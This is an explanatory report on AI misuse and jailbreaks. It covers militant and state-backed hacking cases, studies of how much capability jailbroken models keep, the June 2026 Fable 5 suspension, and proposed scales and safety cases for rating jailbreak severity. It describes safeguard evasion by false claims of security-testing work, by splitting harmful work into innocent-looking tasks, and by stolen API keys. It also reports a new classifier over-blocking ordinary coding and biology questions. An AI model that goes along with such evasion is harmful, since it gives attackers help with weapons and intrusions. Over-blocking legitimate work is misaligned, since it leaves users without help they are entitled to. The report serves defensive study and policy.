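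The evidence is also testimony, and a former fighter may misremember or exaggerate what a chatbot contributed. Most of it concerns 2023 and 2024, though one militant could describe use in 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved significantly since then. Some have, but those against conventional attacks have probably improved less. The US Government Accountability Office's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that its testers set off safeguards on all four platforms in spring 2026 and got round them with common techniques.

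Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", according to Juelich, quoted by The Decoder. Juelich treats the findings as a warning about chemical and biological weapons too, because some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

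The hackers got past Claude's refusal training by falsely claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by splitting the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate. Glukhov and colleagues had described two years earlier how requests that seem harmless individually can together produce a harmful result. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the hackers' sustained activity, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic banned their accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

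Claude mainly saved the hackers labour. They relied on widely available open-source tools, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle handle five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because someone had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included stolen passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery.

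Anthropic is the only source for most of these details. It does not name the victims, and its report contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that outside investigators could compare with their own records. Anthropic also sees only what the hackers did with Claude, and they may have used other models. A well-resourced state group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, though probably more slowly.

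### Safeguards that blocked most requests

In two cases from 2026, safeguards partly worked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions.

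The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell produced a working weapon. However, the cell had already built simulation tools with Claude's help, and because these run offline, it could still use them after Anthropic banned its accounts.

In the other case, an Iranian operator built spyware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into smaller pieces. A test that used only the openly malicious requests would have made the safeguards look much better than they were.

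### Misuse without a jailbreak

Some misuse never triggers a safeguard. Boko Haram's fighters asked a chatbot how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches, practised, then did it in an attack. Juelich told the news agency AFP, in the interview that eNCA carried, that such requests are not necessarily nefarious, but that safeguards should have stopped the ones about explosives. Refusing to discuss motorcycle jumps would frustrate many ordinary motorcyclists and barely hinder Boko Haram.

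Safeguards can also miss requests that deserve more suspicion. ASIS International reports that in tests by Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. If the testers asked plainly, the other 43% needed no jailbreak.

Criminal hackers often have little need for a jailbreak either, because much of their work looks like ordinary programming or security testing. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, and doesn't mention a jailbreak in its account of them. In one operation, the hackers copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

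The ShinyHunters affiliates also stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model, and used one of them for about three weeks. A stolen key gets around account safeguards because the requests seem to come from the customer who owns it. An identity check would show a legitimate business, and a ban first affects the victim, who is also billed for the usage. Refusal training and classifiers still apply. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys.

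Stronger defences against jailbreaks would therefore have done little to stop some of the misuse recorded in 2026. Protecting customers' keys and noticing sudden changes in how an account is used would probably have helped more in these cases.

### Testing whether jailbroken answers are any good

Even when a jailbreak works, the answer may be wrong. Checking this directly is difficult, since a researcher would have to find out whether, say, a set of bomb instructions worked. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers instead. They made models treat mathematics or biology as forbidden, either by telling or training them to refuse or by rewording the questions to sound dangerous. They then tried eight known jailbreaks and measured the loss in accuracy:

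jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy.

The calculation counts only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer.

The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the jailbreak. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The worst jailbreak reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%, while others barely lowered it. Refusal training had therefore left the model's ability intact, and the jailbreaks caused the loss. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss in accuracy was 26%.

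Nikolić and colleagues found no apparent relation between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how good the answers were. A study that counts every answer as a success may therefore greatly overstate the danger. The researchers also found that jailbreaks reduced answer quality about as much in larger models as in smaller ones, which suggested that this loss of quality might continue to protect people as models improved.

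There is less reason for that hope with newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on Anthropic models ranging from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a careful attacker might. The average loss of capability was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort.

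The table gives the percentage of harmless questions that each model answered correctly, normally and on average across the jailbreaks.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biology knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
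| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Cloning procedures (CloningScenarios) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Most of Opus's average loss comes from the cloning questions. Without them, the average would be about 3.5%. The cloning results also show that a larger percentage loss doesn't always mean less help for an attacker. Raising Opus's thinking effort increased its jailbroken score on those questions from 62.7% to 73.2%, so an attacker would have got better help. Its loss still grew from 17% to 25%, because its normal score improved faster than its jailbroken one.

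Many jailbreaks disguise the request, and an audit of the models' answers suggests that one reason for the trend is that the stronger models could understand disguised requests that confused the weaker ones. The two studies used mostly different models, questions and attacks, so it is hard to know why they disagree about the effect of capability. Still, the comparison within one family of models is good evidence that the tax shrinks as models get stronger, at least for short questions.

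Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the average performance loss matters less than the loss from those that still do. AISI's automated technique got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers on three models and reduced performance by less than 5%.

The loss may be larger on long tasks. In a preliminary test with nine jailbreaks, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training scored 58.6% on 30 open-ended biology research tasks. The jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, to about 35%, although one reduced it by only 1.7%. Zhu and colleagues caution that an attacker who adapted the jailbreaks better might preserve more of the model's ability. OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak that barely reduced GPT-5.6's performance on long hacking tasks, which supports this.

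An attacker who can choose among jailbreaks would use one that reduces the model's ability only slightly, so a high average loss offers little protection. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) not rely on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of ability. That seems right for the strongest models. Neither study measures how much correct answers to harmless questions would help someone build a working weapon.

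### What one more jailbreak adds

A developer can admit that a jailbreak works but argue that it hardly matters, because the attacker could get the same help from a website, a weaker model or an open-weight model. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it said other public models could do what the Fable 5 jailbreak did.

Some of the recorded cases support this argument. The espionage group's tools were mostly open source, and the Yemeni cell had its offline simulations. Anthropic also describes a China-based developer of electronic-warfare software who ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Banning such a person from one service may only delay them briefly.

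Information on a website is an imperfect substitute for a chatbot, however. Juelich told AFP that step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions gave the militants something new. A chatbot can try to explain why a particular device failed, which a manual cannot do.

Other models are better substitutes, but their availability is also worrying. Boko Haram's users switched models when one refused, and FAR.AI found that some companies' models cost far less to break than others'. Attackers can look for the most capable model they can break, so one careless developer can undo much of the benefit of its competitors' safeguards.

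In an invented example, an attacker has an 8% chance of causing some serious harm with the best open-weight model. Three hosted models would each raise the chance to 12% if jailbroken, and all three are easy to jailbreak. Each company can truthfully say that a new jailbreak for its model adds no risk, since the attacker can already use the other two. But together the three models add four percentage points, and that risk would disappear only if all three companies fixed their safeguards, so the availability of substitutes is a bad reason for all of them to do nothing.

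Now suppose a fourth company releases a stronger model that would raise the chance to 20%. A jailbreak for this model adds eight percentage points, because nothing else available is as good. The gap between the best model and the best alternative determines how much the jailbreak matters. In Zhu and colleagues' results, jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than ordinary Haiku 4.5 on all five sets of questions. This suggests that much of the gap remains after jailbreaking, and that an attacker who could jailbreak Opus would have little reason to use Haiku instead.

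The gap also closes as open-weight models catch up, and AISI found that this takes only months for cyber abilities. The argument from substitutes is therefore strong for help that older models already give, such as advice on conventional tactics, but weak for help that only the newest model can give.

Researchers could directly test how much a jailbreak helps by giving similar groups of people the same difficult task, with one group using a search engine, another an open-weight model and a third a jailbroken frontier model. The recorded cases have no such comparison groups. The Yemeni cell's rocket performed very poorly, for example, but nobody knows how it would have flown without Claude.

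### Cases nobody counts

Companies can report only the misuse they detect. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. About two-thirds of them used AI to write malware or other offensive tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic missed about 90 accounts if it caught 90% of those engaged in cyber misuse, and about 7,500 if it caught 10%.

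The overlap between the two detection methods would allow a rough estimate of how many misused accounts neither one found. For example, if automated safeguards found 600 accounts, investigators found 400, and both found 168, then investigators found 28% of the accounts that the safeguards caught. If they found the same share of all misused accounts, the total would be 400 / 0.28, or about 1,430, and both methods would have missed about 600 of them. These estimates would be too low if some accounts were easy for both methods to find.

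The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how many people are involved. The Iranian operator used free accounts across 16 separate organisations registered with Anthropic. Conversely, DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, a group that counters online threats, saw extremists sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

A lack of recorded cases is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. Stronger safeguards may have stopped attackers or sent them elsewhere. But Anthropic may have missed some misuse, and Fable 5 was offline for part of that period.

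Attackers who gave up are missing from the record too. Juelich interviewed former members of a group that had adopted AI and found it useful. If a group went back to its old manuals after a few refusals, the safeguards would have worked, but the group would have little reason to tell anyone. Looking only at attackers' known successes makes safeguards seem weaker than they are, while undetected misuse makes them seem stronger. Nobody knows which error is larger.

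The number of attempts is usually missing as well. Ten known successes could come from 20 attempts or from 20,000, a success rate of 50% or 0.05%. Anthropic's figure for the Iranian operator, nine refusals out of ten, is a rare exception, but it leaves out the smaller requests that followed. Developers could publish how many accounts they block for each kind of misuse and how many of those users they later find on new accounts.

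Blocked attempts at the most serious harm are rarer and even harder to judge. Anthropic says it has stopped research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. A blocked request doesn't show whether the person had a laboratory or any real chance of making a weapon.

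## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A successful jailbreak can be as hard to interpret as a blocked request. In June 2026 the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that officials treated as a threat to national security and Anthropic considered minor. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) describes this as the first time the US used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

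### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On the same day it gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. In the month before the release, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's cyber safeguards. The US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, though AISI had found a jailbreak that Anthropic evidently didn't count as universal.

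Amazon is a Glasswing partner and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Its researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks despite safeguards meant to withhold it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Politico's unnamed source said the government had asked the company for feedback on the model.

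Officials then had several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. Its older models stayed online.

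An order based on nationality is an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use the same prompts as a foreign one. The order stopped both only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. A company that verified its users' nationality could have kept the model running for Americans without fixing its safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they now need such checks.

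### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them, and that export controls were a last resort. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. Both accounts could be accurate if the 90-minute deadline came at the end of the calls.

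Neither side disputes that Anthropic kept the model online until the order arrived. Officials say Anthropic could have repaired the model instead, but training a new classifier and getting the controls lifted took until the end of the month. On Friday, Anthropic probably had time only to withdraw the model or, as a stopgap, block a much wider range of cyber requests.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. The Amazon report showed Fable 5 identifying software vulnerabilities and writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tried the demonstration on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce it.

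This is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report, but weaker evidence about what the same technique could have found elsewhere. If no other public model could find one in 20 of the flaws the technique could reveal, a sample of ten flaws would still include none of these about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It may well be right, but testers would need to check by trying the technique on software with flaws that weaker models are known to miss.

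The government's evidence is harder to assess because officials have published little of it. By Anthropic's account, they gave no details in the order and described the jailbreak only verbally. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but could not say what that suspicion was based on. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. If officials had evidence that someone was using the jailbreak, that would help explain why they acted so quickly.

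Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in conflict. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its contract with the Pentagon. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition. Anthropic had called the first Mythos model too dangerous for general release, and it was asking officials to trust the safeguards that separated Fable from Mythos.

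### The return with a stricter classifier

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it for a set of US organisations, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

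The fix was a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers it misses may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic does not say how well it handles other techniques. OpenAI blocked each jailbreak that AISI reported in GPT-5.6, but AISI still expected to find similar ones, and Fable 5 could also have similar jailbreaks left to find.

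Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI, the US counterpart of AISI, reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the controls. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had considered too weak to leave in use. CAISI's own test results would be more useful than Anthropic's summary of them.

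The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding tasks more restricted after the return, and that the model would not answer basic questions in biology. Anthropic said it would try to reduce unnecessary blocks. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

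### What the order can have achieved

Nobody has published an estimate of how much risk the order removed. Attackers could not use Fable 5 while it was offline, but if Anthropic is right, they could get the same help from older models, so the order prevented almost nothing. If the technique could have exposed abilities that no other public model had, the order may have prevented serious harm. Judging the order therefore requires knowing how dangerous the jailbreak was, which Anthropic and the government disputed.

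The order also hurt defenders. Glasswing partners had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, or longer if they were not on the list of 26 June, although they still had Anthropic's older models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that such orders could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. That would be a serious loss, because companies give government red teams access to their models voluntarily.

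One suspension is not enough to predict how often governments will suspend models. In July FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini, and AISI was finding them in GPT-5.6 shortly before its release, but no government issued a similar order for any of those models. In June an administration official had told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed Mythos's level of capability, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. The number of future orders may therefore depend more on how many models exceed that level, and on how officials react, than on how many jailbreaks people find.

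The case is much better evidence that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak. Two weeks after the order, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), still described the severity as contested. Even the number of jailbreaks was uncertain. CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, while Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

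### Four classes of cyber request

Soon after the return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block. It sorts requests into four classes.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
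| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs, security training | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Finding vulnerabilities can fall into either of two of the classes, depending on what other models can do. The right class is difficult to judge from a request, since a programmer who asks for a code check doesn't know what the model will find. Help with finding a certain kind of flaw also drops from high risk to low risk once a rival model can find it, so Anthropic has to keep comparing Fable with its competitors.

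Anthropic handles this uncertainty with the safety margin, which covers much of the low-risk class and some of the benign class. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique reached this margin but did not get past it.

A wider margin makes a jailbreak more likely to unlock something harmless. In an invented example, 100 kinds of request are dangerous. The classifiers block all of them, plus 50 harmless kinds with a narrow margin or 300 with a wide one. If a jailbreak unlocks one blocked kind at random, widening the margin raises the chance that this kind is harmless from a third to three quarters. Real jailbreaks probably unlock harmless requests even more often, because requests near the boundary are easier to get past a classifier.

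So a cautious developer may receive many reports of jailbreaks that unlock nothing dangerous. But outsiders may not be able to tell whether the model refuses a request because it is dangerous or only out of caution. The list makes this easier to tell, but Anthropic published it only after the dispute, and it would have been more useful on the day of release.

### Scoring a jailbreak from 0 to 4

With the list, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels are none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4), and each level above low is several times as serious as the one below it. A scorer finds the level by rating the jailbreak on four axes.

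| Axis | Question | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners or weaker models give the same help | It greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
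| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public |

The scorer adds up the four ratings to get a provisional level. People can raise this level but not lower it, for example because a fix is unlikely soon or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

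In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that finds the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool can, scores above zero for capability gain, so the scorer goes on to the other axes. If the jailbreak finds only this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, which keeps the total down. But one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, so the final level could still be high.

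Today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, the same jailbreak is CJS-0 even if the prompt is all over the internet and works on the first try. That rating is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it doesn't mean the safeguards are strong, because they fail just as badly today as they would have in 2021. The Amazon jailbreak would probably also score zero or close to it if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Amazon had still found a real gap in the safeguards, and Anthropic could reasonably fix it while arguing that it was no reason to take the model offline.

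Under the draft, a jailbreak's rating depends heavily on whether it provides no capability gain or a little. If all four axes run from 0 to 4, a public, effortless jailbreak that works on everything gets a total of 13 out of 16 when its capability gain is 1, but no total when its capability gain is 0. A developer and a government could agree about almost everything and still rate the same jailbreak several levels apart because they disagreed about whether some other tool was quite as good.

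Adding the ratings also treats very different jailbreaks as equal. One that gives experts powerful help with many tasks, but is secret and hard to use, might score 4, 4, 0 and 0, for a total of 8. Another that gives slight help with a few tasks, but is easy to find and use, might score 1, 1, 3 and 3, which is also 8. Scorers can correct this by raising the level of the more dangerous one, if they notice the problem. Multiplying the ratings would reflect risk more closely, but a zero on any axis would then make the whole score zero, which would be wrong for a dangerous jailbreak that is secret but might leak.

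### Other scales and who does the scoring

CNAS proposed a different set of axes in June: how many requests a jailbreak works on, how long a task it can sustain, how dangerous the unlocked help is, and how many people can obtain it. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for sustained tasks. It probably should have one for cybersecurity, where a jailbreak that works for single questions may fail on an attack of a hundred steps. CNAS would also match the response to the jailbreak's severity: repairing it, checking users' identities, or, in the most severe cases, cutting off public access. The officials say that in June they asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw the model before they issued the order, which cut off public access.

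In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that it rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The Forum may be a better place for a common scale because its members include OpenAI, which Anthropic did not name among its partners in drafting the CJS. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members have also had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses. A shared scale would help them identify which reports are urgent.

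Both proposals resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber, welcomes the idea but warns against repeating CVSS's mistakes. A CVSS base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. The newsletter cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on these scores.

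A jailbreak scale could have the same weakness. Resilient Cyber gives the example of one jailbreak that could cause different amounts of damage when used against a customer-service chatbot and against a model that controls a company's live systems. Anthropic can't know about every such system, so its customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most would not bother, as happened with CVSS.

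Experts told CyberScoop that the criticisms of CVSS were mostly unwarranted, because even an imperfect score helps defenders quickly grasp how severe a flaw is. Even a rough scale for jailbreaks would have helped considerably in June, because officials and Anthropic would have had to say whether they disagreed about what the jailbreak could do, how many tasks it worked on or how easily others could find it. They could then have tested the point in dispute.

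Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the CJS but point out that companies have a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and has had companies contest its severity ratings. They propose that an independent expert hear appeals against a company's score, and that the company publish how often it overrules the expert. Resilient Cyber would rather move the CJS itself to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Resilient Cyber's author helped found OWASP's scoring project for AI and admits to being biased in its favour.

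CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the scoring. They could test a jailbreak on many companies' models and use secret information about attackers that no private grader has. But CAISI belongs to the department that would issue any export-control order, and in June the government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, whose model it was judging. Amazon wasn't neutral either, since it sells access to Claude and was a partner in Glasswing.

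It would help to know how much a jailbreak's score depends on who assigns it. CVSS users often give the same flaw different scores, and capability gain is probably harder to judge than most of what they rate. Anthropic, CAISI and an outside group could each score the same 20 old jailbreaks without seeing the others' results. If their scores often differed by two levels, neither a company nor a government should rely on one scorer's rating to decide whether to shut down a model.

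## The argument that developers should explain residual risk

A severity scale helps people respond to a jailbreak that somebody has already found. Long before that, the developer has to decide whether to release a model whose safeguards will probably fail at some point. Many researchers, and more recently some politicians, want developers to explain that decision. Their argument runs roughly like this:

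1. Skilled people with enough time can break the safeguards on even the best-defended models.
2. So the presence of safeguards doesn't show that a release is safe enough. That depends on how often they fail and how much harm follows.
3. The developer knows more than anyone else about the risk that remains, and it profits from the release.
4. The developer should therefore have to state what risk remains, why it considers that risk acceptable, and what it will do when a safeguard fails.

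OpenAI and Anthropic both concede that their safeguards can be broken. Developers have some of the knowledge needed to explain the residual risk, because only they see real customer traffic and can switch the safeguards off at will. But they have no special knowledge of how many people want to make a nerve agent. A government may know much more about that, so a developer can't write the whole explanation by itself.

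Developers profit from their models, which is a reason to ask them to explain the residual risk but an equally good reason to doubt what they say. Several versions of the proposal therefore have someone outside the company check the explanation.

### Who wants an explanation, and in what form

The mildest demand is for more complete test results. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call for companies to publish how dangerous a model is both with and without its safeguards. A model that appears safe with its safeguards on may have little dangerous ability, or it may have a great deal that a jailbreak would unlock. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's brief version of the argument, points out that without testing the model with its safeguards off, nobody can judge how much risk would arise if they failed.

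In its principles for evaluating safeguards, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, list the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, and plan regular reassessments. Developers then explain in writing why they think this is enough. AISI suggests that outside parties review this justification, and that companies might publish a redacted version.

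In November 2026 British MPs took up a similar demand. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of safety evidence before release as one of ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The committee also argues that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept, which implies that developers may describe the residual risk but should not decide whether to accept it.

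*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes the most demanding version of this argument. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but speak only for themselves, want each company to estimate the total risk it creates and how reliable its safeguards are, say how much residual risk it will accept, and explain how it arrived at every number. The company should then either stop or state why continuing is worth the risk.

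Some developers accept part of this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) showing that misuse risk is "tolerably low". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes making structured safety documentation compulsory before a company continues certain large training runs. However, that proposal covers models misbehaving in training, not customers misusing them.

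### A worked safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows what a developer could write. In its example, a hypothetical company hosts a model that could give someone real help in causing large-scale harm. The company claims that the model, with its safeguards, adds less than a stated amount of expected harm per year, and the rest of the document supports that claim.

| Part of the explanation | What the example contains | Where it comes from |
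|---|---|---|
| Attackers considered | Novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 | The company's choice, with expert advice |
| Effort to break in | Hours that red-teamers spend to get each further request answered | Measurement |
| Uplift | Added harm per year compared with a world without the model | Tests of the model, plus expert estimates |
| Detection | Time that attackers lose to account bans | A separate test, which experts adjust for illegal methods |
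| Time to repair | One month | A placeholder that the paper calls arbitrary |
| Condition for withdrawal | Forecast risk is about to pass the limit and repairs won't bring it down in time | The company's own limit |

To measure effort, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers a realistic route to the harm. Red-teamers try to get them answered, in any order and any wording, and the company records how many requests succeed and how many hours that takes. Each answer scores between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. When the company would have banned a red-teamer, it tells them so and adds to their hours the time that a second team needed to get round the identity checks. It doesn't ban them during the test because they would then spend it opening accounts.

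The company also has to make sure the red team tries hard. In the example, it pays contractors a bonus for raising the estimated risk, drops those who do much worse than the others, and avoids anyone who owns its shares.

The next step converts hours into risk. Suppose that without safeguards an attacker makes *Q* useful requests a day, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Getting those requests past the safeguards takes a further *E*(*r*) days. The example assumes that the attacker makes the same progress as before, only later:

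chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, with safeguards = chance of success after *r*/*Q* days, without them.

Suppose an attacker needs to make 300 requests and makes five a day. The work takes 60 days without safeguards, or 150 if evading them adds 90 days. If 40% of attackers would persist for 60 days but only 10% for 150, the safeguards cut the number who finish by three quarters, even though every attacker could have broken them eventually.

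The most useful idea in the paper is probably that safeguards anyone can eventually break may still prevent most of the harm, because most people give up. A shared jailbreak is so damaging because it can remove the 90 days for everybody at once.

The company therefore keeps testing after release. Its red team searches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, and the company buys one if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It retrains its safeguards on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. If the forecast risk still approaches the limit, the company has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

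In the paper's simulation, risk takes three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, because attackers need time to use the help they get. That result depends on the simulation's inputs, and taking a month to respond would be far too slow for an attack that needs only a few days of help. According to the paper, this kind of case is hard to make where a small number of requests can do significant damage. This seriously limits its use in cybersecurity, where an operation like that of the ShinyHunters affiliates can be over in two days.

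The choice of attackers in a safety case matters just as much. Boko Haram's AI units had outside support, so a safety case about lone novices would not cover them. A state espionage group would be even further outside the scope of that case.

### The sum, with invented numbers

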